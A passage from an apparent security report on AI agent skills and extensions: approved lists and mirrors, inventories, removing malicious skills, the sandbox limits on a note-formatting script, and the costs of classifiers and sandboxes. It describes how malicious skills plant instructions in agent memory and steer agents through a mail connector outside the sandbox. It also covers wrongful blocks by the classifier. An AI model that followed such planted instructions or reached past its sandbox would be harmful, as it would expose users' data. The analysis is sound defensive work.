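An organisation can limit its staff to extensions on an approved list. OWASP suggests an internal mirror, a private copy of the approved files from which employees install. This keeps out new malicious skills and holds back new versions of existing skills until someone approves them. It doesn't limit what an approved extension can do. An employee could also bypass the list by copying a skill's folder by hand, unless the harness or the computer enforces it.

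An inventory records which extensions and versions are installed on which machines. It doesn't block anything, but without it an organisation that learns of a malicious skill can't tell who has it installed. OWASP also recommends storing a hash of each installed skill and raising an alert if the files change.

Delisting leaves installed copies in place, and a deleted skill may have left instructions in the files where the agent keeps its identity and memory. A thorough removal therefore covers several places:

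- the extension's files, and any copies in shared projects
- hooks, MCP servers and permission rules that it added to the agent's settings
- the agent's memory and standing instructions
- tokens, passwords and keys that it could have read

Revoking the tokens should come early, as it did after the Drift theft, because it works even against copies that nobody has found.

### The note formatter under each limit

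The developer's note-formatting skill needs to read one note and write it back, but on a laptop its script starts with all the access her account has. The table adds limits one at a time and shows what the script can still reach after each one.

| Limit added | Status | What the script can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Signed release on an approved list | Recommended by OWASP, available in places | Everything the developer's account can reach |
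| Approval of the command | Deployed | The same, once the script starts |
| Claude Code's default sandbox | Deployed, but she must turn it on | Most files for reading, the notes folder for writing, and approved websites |
| Stricter sandbox settings, with no approved websites | Deployed, but she must configure them | Every note in the folder, and the service password unless she removes it from the environment |
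| The harness passes in one note and saves the result | A design, not a standard feature | That note's text |

The sandbox is the most effective limit available now. Even with all the limits in place, a malicious script could damage the note or add instructions to it that an agent might later follow.

All of these rows concern the script. The skill's written instructions can still direct the agent to use its other tools, including a mail connector that runs outside the sandbox. To limit this, the harness could run the skill in a subagent that has only the named note and the formatting script, and therefore cannot send mail. The subagent's reply could still contain a harmful instruction, so the main agent would need its own limits. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier reviews a subagent's actions after the subagent finishes, but if it finds a problem, it only adds a warning.

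If the formatter were a local MCP server, the sandbox rows would not apply, and the developer would have to run all of Claude Code in a container that held only her notes.

### Costs for users and publishers

Stricter limits break some useful work. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because users must configure each new capability and some tasks need access to the network or the rest of the computer. When Wu and colleagues deleted excess actions from skills outright, many legitimate tasks failed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests of such limits should measure wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

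The share of sessions with a blocked action doesn't show how many dangerous actions a classifier stopped, because small false-alarm rates add up over a long session. Anthropic reports that the auto-mode classifier blocked an action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if a typical session had 25 actions for the classifier to review, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be enough to produce a wrongful block in about 10% of sessions. A wrongful block usually does little harm, since the agent can try another way.

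Some of the work falls on publishers. A company can manage signing keys, keep a manifest for each platform and answer a customer's security questions, but a volunteer who wrote a note formatter in an evening may not bother, and might stop publishing it. The MCP registry keeps its requirement easy to meet by accepting a free GitHub account as proof of a name. OWASP's suggestion to display install counts and reputation could favour established publishers, and attackers can inflate those numbers. Approved lists have a similar effect, because a reviewer with little time will probably look at popular extensions first.

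Sandboxes put less of this burden on small publishers. If harnesses ran every skill's script with access to only the files the user named, the publisher of a simple formatter would have nothing to declare. Only publishers who wanted more access would need to ask for it and explain why.
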